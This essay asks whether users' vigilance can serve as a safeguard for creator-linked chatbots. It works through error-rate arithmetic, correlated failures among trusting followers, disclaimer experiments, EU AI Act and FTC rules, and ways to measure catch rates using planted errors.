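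Sen and Lee recommend that chatbots correct their own mistakes because doing so doesn't damage their credibility. But they measured credibility only after the correction, so they can't tell whether Drew lost some trust in every group. If the aim is to keep users alert, preserving trust may also be the wrong goal. A follower who hears the correction about spinach from the creator's own chatbot learns the right fact, but may admire the chatbot's honesty so much that she checks its next answer no more than before. The experiment didn't include a next answer, so it couldn't test this.

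The dietitian can also produce his own feedback by looking up one answer in ten, chosen at random, including answers that look fine. This takes little time and keeps his estimate based on answers he has checked, but it works slowly. If 5% of the answers are wrong and he catches 80% of the errors in the answers he checks, he will find an average of one error for every 250 answers he receives. He would learn much faster if other users told him what they had found.

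## Can user vigilance count as an oversight layer?

A company could count user vigilance among its chatbot's safeguards, but it would first need to know how many errors users catch. Nobody seems to have measured this for creator-linked chatbots, although companies and lawmakers rely on users to catch errors. Some arithmetic suggests that even expert users catch few errors if they check few answers, and that extra users add little if they all trust the same creator.

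### Where users already have the last check

The most familiar example of relying on user vigilance is the notice near the chat window. As of January 2026, ChatGPT's notice said that it could make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Coding agents that ask for approval before they act also leave the last check to the user, although many experienced users turn the prompts off. In professional work, checking is part of the job. A radiologist signs the report whatever the AI suggested, and a dietitian is responsible for a patient's diet plan even if a chatbot supplied a figure in it. Consumer law relies on users less directly, through the test of whether a product would mislead a reasonable consumer. If a regulator expects that consumer to take more care, a company can leave more for her to find out.

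The radiologist at least has paid time to look at the image, while users who see a notice to check get no time, training or new reason to do it.

Researchers in Germany tested a notice of this kind on 508 adults. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about it. Some also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.11) or how credible they found its answers (p = 0.15). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

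Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about it afterwards. But excluding them didn't change the result. The researchers also suspect the wording was too general, and suggest testing warnings about specific pieces of information.

The answers in the experiment were correct, so people who kept believing them made no mistake. The researchers also measured ratings, not whether people checked the answers, so the experiment is good evidence that a general disclaimer has little effect on people's beliefs but weaker evidence that it has little effect on their scrutiny.

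In a second experiment, the same team gave 1,059 people the same information about sunscreen but told some it came from a scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). They also rated the source as more objective when the text appeared gradually, as in a chat, than when it appeared all at once. A creator-linked chatbot usually has a human name and a chat window, so a disclaimer would have to overcome the favourable effects of both.

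The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has also found vague warnings inadequate. According to its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency tested advertisements containing customer testimonials with either a clear "Results not typical" notice or a longer, stronger one. Neither notice did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical. The FTC now tells advertisers to state what customers can generally expect, for example that the average homeowner saves $35 a month with a new heat pump.

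A chatbot could do the same. The dietitian would learn much more from "In tests, 5 of 100 answers about kidney diets contained a wrong figure" than from "can make mistakes", which he already knew. The company would have to run the tests first.

### How many errors get through

If a user checks some share of a chatbot's answers and detects some share of the errors in those she checks, then

errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share checked × detection rate)

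The table applies this to a chatbot that gets 5% of its answers wrong. The other numbers are invented too.

| User | Share checked | Detection rate | Errors that get through, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who never checks | 0% | Any | 5.0% |
| Expert | 20% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Novice | 90% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Expert who checks half as often because of a trusted name | 10% | 80% | 4.6% |
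| Novice who checks as rarely as that | 10% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Perfect detector | 10% | 100% | 4.5% |

The expert is twice as good as the novice at detecting errors but lets more of them through, because he checks so few answers. He would have to check 45% of the answers to do as well as the novice.

A novice who checks 90% of answers is probably rare. In the experiment on coffee and heart health, two-thirds of participants opened no sources. The last three rows are therefore more realistic, and they weaken the case for expertise as a safeguard. When people check only a tenth of the answers, it hardly matters whether they detect 40% of the errors in those answers or all of them. A developer who reduced the chatbot's error rate from 5% to 4% would remove more errors than the expert who checks 20% of its answers would catch.

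Unlike the earlier formula for catching errors, this one leaves out errors that people notice without deliberately checking. If the expert in the second row also noticed 10% of errors this way, 3.8% would get through, which is still more than the novice's 3.2%. The formula also assumes that people correct every error they detect, which some radiology residents didn't do, and it ignores correct answers that people wrongly reject.

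A bigger problem is that "share checked" should mean the share of *wrong* answers that the user checks. The expert may check only 20% of all answers but choose them well enough to include 60% of the wrong ones. Then only 2.6% get through, and he does much better than the novice. This is the strongest reason to expect expertise to help, since knowing which questions are hard is a large part of knowing a subject. But a trusted name could misdirect the expert's checking. The dietitian might check what the chatbot says about supplements, where he expects a sales pitch, and accept what it says about kidney disease without checking.

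The terms of the formula can also affect each other. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better systems are harder to supervise because accuracy makes people trust a system, and people who trust it are less likely to detect its failures. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and wary experts check 90% of its answers and detect 80% of the errors in those they check. Then 1.4% of answers are errors that get through. If a new model cuts the error rate to 2% but the experts relax and check only 20% of answers, the figure rises to about 1.7%, so users are slightly worse off with the better chatbot.

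This won't always happen. If the experts had been checking only half of the answers to begin with, the new model would have reduced the figure from 3% to 1.7%. But because it can happen, a company can't measure how much users catch with one model and assume the same number holds for the next.

### Why a thousand followers are not a thousand checks

One expert who catches 16% of errors (20% × 80%) isn't much of a safeguard, but a popular creator may have thousands of expert followers. If 20 dietitians receive the same wrong protein figure and each independently has a 16% chance of catching it, the chance that all of them miss it is 3% (0.84²⁰). With 100 dietitians, it is practically zero.

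This calculation works only if the dietitians miss errors independently. People who trust the same creator for the same reasons probably don't, because they trust her on the same topics and skip the same checks. Throughout the table below, dietitians check 20% of answers on average and errors are equally common on every topic. Only the spread of the checks differs.

| How the checks are spread | Chance that all 20 dietitians miss an error |
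|---|---|
| 20% of answers on every topic | 3% |
| 60% on a fifth of topics, 10% on the rest | 15% |
| All answers on a fifth of topics, none on the rest | 80% |

In the last row, adding more dietitians doesn't help, because none of them ever checks the topic.

Users' checks can also fail together. If the chatbot took its figure from one of the writer's old posts, a follower who looks it up on her website will find the same error and be reassured. People who ask a second chatbot may get an answer from the same underlying model. Twenty dietitians who each consult the clinical guideline provide a much stronger check, but they could all misread an ambiguous table in it.

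Even when a user catches an error, other users benefit only if someone reports it and someone fixes it. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so the next dietitian may get a different wrong figure, or the right one. This makes a report harder to act on than a complaint about a misprint, which is the same in every copy of a book.

The chatbot also lacks the users most likely to check its answers. Dietitians who think the writer is careless don't ask her chatbot about their patients. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 dietitians distrust her and would check 80% of the chatbot's answers, while the other 800 trust her and would check 5%. Suppose also that 5% of answers are wrong and that checking catches 80% of errors. A researcher who had randomly recruited dietitians use the chatbot would find that they check 20% of answers on average and that 4.2% of answers are uncaught errors. If only the 800 who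 trust the writer use it in practice, the real figure is 4.8%.

Journalists sometimes test these chatbots, and their tests are valuable because they don't share the followers' trust. But they mostly find failures that a layperson can recognise. They also move on to other stories, while the chatbot may get a new model a month later.

### What the law expects of users

European and American rules are based on quite different assumptions about the person reading the answer. The strictest rule about checking in the EU's AI Act is Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency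 to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They argue that the Act's division of responsibility between the firms that supply AI and those that use it doesn't match what causes the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but it may have little influence over whether a hospital gives its staff enough time to check the AI's output.

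The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Article 14 ignored such problems. The current text doesn't ignore them, but it seems to assume that people who know about automation bias can resist it, and the evidence for this is thin. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on language models and still scored much lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once a person is checking it.

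Article 14 requires more than awareness in one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they defer to the software for the same reason, both could miss close to 20%. Separate verification is therefore most useful when the second person doesn't know the first person's decision and doesn't especially trust the system.

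None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, they probably won't cover the nutrition writer's chatbot, and her followers never agreed to oversee it.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required that users of chatbots like hers be told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the purpose as helping people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. This expects a lot of the user, who has to work out how often the chatbot is wrong about kidney disease from the fact that it is an AI.

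In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim made people harder to persuade, but the label didn't. Some legal scholars fear that labels could even backfire. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) mentions growing evidence that labels deepen people's trust in AI, while discussing chatbots with celebrities' faces. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results give little support to this fear. They could rule out that the label changed people's warmth towards the chatbot by more than 5.2 points out of 100 in either direction. But their experiment used a single short conversation about politics, so it can't settle Krook's main worry, which is about therapy chatbots that people talk to for months.

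The guidelines warn about "banner blindness" and say that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but that riskier contexts, including health advice, are likely to need periodic reminders. A provider therefore has to remind the dietitian often enough that he doesn't forget, but not so often that he stops reading the reminders.

Under the guidelines, a provider deciding whether it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI has to imagine an average member of the likely audience who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If only professionals can use the system, the provider may assume that this person is better informed and more observant. The guidelines' examples of systems that need no notice include one that only properly trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatments.

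The exemption is reasonable in one respect, because a trained radiologist surely knows when she is using AI. But if the notice is meant to prevent over-reliance, the exemption makes sense only if knowing that a tool is AI is enough to prevent over-reliance. The radiologists who graded mammograms knew they were using AI, and even the most experienced misgraded more than half of the images that the AI got wrong. The exemption wouldn't apply to the writer's chatbot, because anyone can open it.

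Another part of Article 50 sets a much higher standard for human checks. Organisations must label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters such as public health, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance, and correcting the spelling doesn't count. If the writer published a model's article on kidney diets under her name after checking only the punctuation, she would have to label it. This standard doesn't apply to answers in a private chat, where the only reviewer is the person who asked.

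In the United States, the FTC's endorsement guides put the duty on the advertiser and the endorser. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser, and using a person's name or likeness can be enough to make a message an endorsement. Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023) adds that bots and virtual influencers may count as endorsers, so advertisers can be liable for what those endorsers say.

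Several of the FTC's rules are hard for an AI likeness to satisfy. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, but a model can generate praise for a powder the writer has never considered. If an advertisement implies that an endorser uses a product, she must use it. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice president of NAD, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, says that an AI influencer can't have used a product and experienced its benefits.

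The rule about experts is the most relevant to the dietitian's problem. Someone presented as an expert in an advertisement must have used her expertise to evaluate the product, at least as thoroughly as other experts would normally need to. So if a platform advertised its nutrition chatbot with the dietitian's name, she would seem to need to test it properly first. If the product then changed materially, the advertiser would need good reason to believe that she still held her opinion, and a new underlying model looks like such a change. These requirements would remove much of the doubt about whether her reputation is evidence of the chatbot's quality.

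But the guides interpret advertising law, so their use here is limited. If the writer sells the chatbot herself, she is the advertiser and not an independent endorser, though she still mustn't deceive anyone. And when the chatbot gives a wrong protein figure without promoting anything, that answer contains no endorsement.

The FTC doesn't assume that users are vigilant. A creator has to disclose a payment if a significant minority of her audience wouldn't expect it, even if most people, including all the dietitians, would. The FTC's Endorsement Guides also treat a supposedly objective review site as deceptive if it sells places in its rankings, even if it discloses that it takes payments. A chatbot that seems to compare protein powders impartially but puts its sponsor's first is arguably deceptive in the same way.

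In July 2026 the FTC went further in a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The agency holds that consumers accept AI outputs without independent fact-checking more than 90% of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). It concludes that consumers can reasonably expect AI systems not to have secret objectives that distort the answers. Companies could change this expectation with disclosures, but the National Law Review notes that these would have to be strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the marketing or the product's design. Showing the creator's face on every reply might well create such an impression.

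The digital rights group EFF (2026) has urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and would exceed the agency's legal authority. In these objections, which concern the government's power over speech, EFF doesn't dispute that people rarely check AI outputs.

The 90% figure warrants some caution because it supports the FTC's own legal argument, and an average for consumers doesn't show what a dietitian does with a patient's diet. If it is roughly right, users check less than 10% of answers. By the formula, more than 4.5% of all answers from a chatbot with a 5% error rate would then be undetected errors, even if users caught every error in the answers they checked. People in the experiments behaved more like the FTC's consumer, who believes what she reads, than like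 the circumspect person in European guidance, who adjusts her trust once she knows what she's talking to.

### Why users still belong in the count

None of this justifies leaving users out of oversight, because they know things that no test before launch could cover. The dietitian, for example, would know if his patient had been losing weight.

Users are also the last safeguard before anyone gets hurt, and even a weak one stops many errors at scale. If a chatbot gives a million answers a month and 5% are wrong, users who catch 16% of the errors stop 8,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those catches is reported, the company gets 80 reports a month. One good report could lead to a correction that protects everyone, so users may be more useful as a source of reports than as a filter.

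But the company would have to interpret the reports carefully. If followers distrust the chatbot's answers about supplements but trust those about kidney disease, they will mostly report problems with supplement answers, no matter how bad the kidney disease answers are.

Users can also leave, which gives a company a reason to fix its chatbot even without a regulator. This works best when users can tell that the chatbot is bad. But those who catch errors are more likely to leave, and those who remain catch fewer. A company that watches only its current users could therefore see complaints fall and satisfaction rise while the chatbot stays just as inaccurate.

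It seems best to keep users as a safeguard but, when estimating safety, assume they catch nothing until someone has measured what they catch. A company would then have to use testing, restrictions on what its chatbot answers, or both to show that the chatbot is safe enough even if nobody checks its answers. Users obviously catch some mistakes, so this assumption is too pessimistic, but it errs on the side of safety because the real result will be better than the company promised.

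A fair objection is that this could keep useful products from people. A chatbot for professionals that is wrong 5% of the time might be too dangerous on its own but very helpful to people who check its answers. A company that wants to rely on that checking has a good reason to measure how well it works.

### What would justify a number

Planted errors can measure how many errors users catch, as well as give users feedback. If users catch 16 out of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate, allowing for chance, is probably between 10% and 24%. With a 5% error rate, between 3.8% and 4.5% of all answers would then contain errors that users miss, a range narrow enough to be useful.

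Errors planted to test users' vigilance have to resemble real ones. Users would catch absurd figures too easily, so the test needs subtle errors and omissions, such as an answer that fails to mention a drug interaction. Planted errors also have to be rare. If every second answer contained one, people would soon start checking everything, and the test would overstate their usual vigilance. At one planted error per 100 answers, a company needs 10,000 answers to plant 100. To avoid harming patients, researchers could use volunteers who work on fictional cases, though people may be more careful, or less, when they know no patient is at risk.

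Comparing how often users catch errors with and without the creator's name requires more planted errors. If users catch 16% without the name and 8% with it, a study needs roughly 260 planted errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each person saw several errors, since one careless person would then count several times. The participants should be people who chose to follow the creator; otherwise the study will include sceptics who would never have used her chatbot.

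Logs of the sources people open would help explain why they miss errors. If users open the right guideline and still accept the wrong figure, a clearer guideline or better training might help. If they never open it, the company might put a link to the right page next to the figure. The logs won't show when the dietitian uses a printed guideline or his memory, so a record of him catching an error without opening a link isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers should also count the correct answers people reject, so that they don't mistake general distrust for vigilance.

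Researchers should retest the same people after three and six months, and whenever the company changes the underlying model. They should also try to test people who have stopped using the chatbot, and ask why they left. If the catch rate drops from 16% to 5%, the company should use 5%, since most of the chatbot's answers go to people past their first week.

These measurements cover only the users, but the formula also includes the chatbot's error rate. Whoever measures it shouldn't rely on the creator's reputation any more than the dietitian should. They could remove the creator's name, picture and favourite phrases from the answers, and have specialists grade them against current guidelines without knowing whose chatbot wrote them. They should report the results separately for each subject. Even if specialists find no errors in the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions about kidney diets,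 they can be 95% confident only that the error rate on that subject is below about 1%.

Researchers can test for correlated failure by showing each planted error to many users. If 20 dietitians see the same 50 errors, and each independently has a 16% chance of catching each one, about one or two errors should escape all 20. If the dietitians check mostly the same fifth of topics, as in the middle row of the earlier table, seven or eight should escape. The company could also use the list of errors that nobody caught to choose which topics specialists should check before the answers reach anyone.
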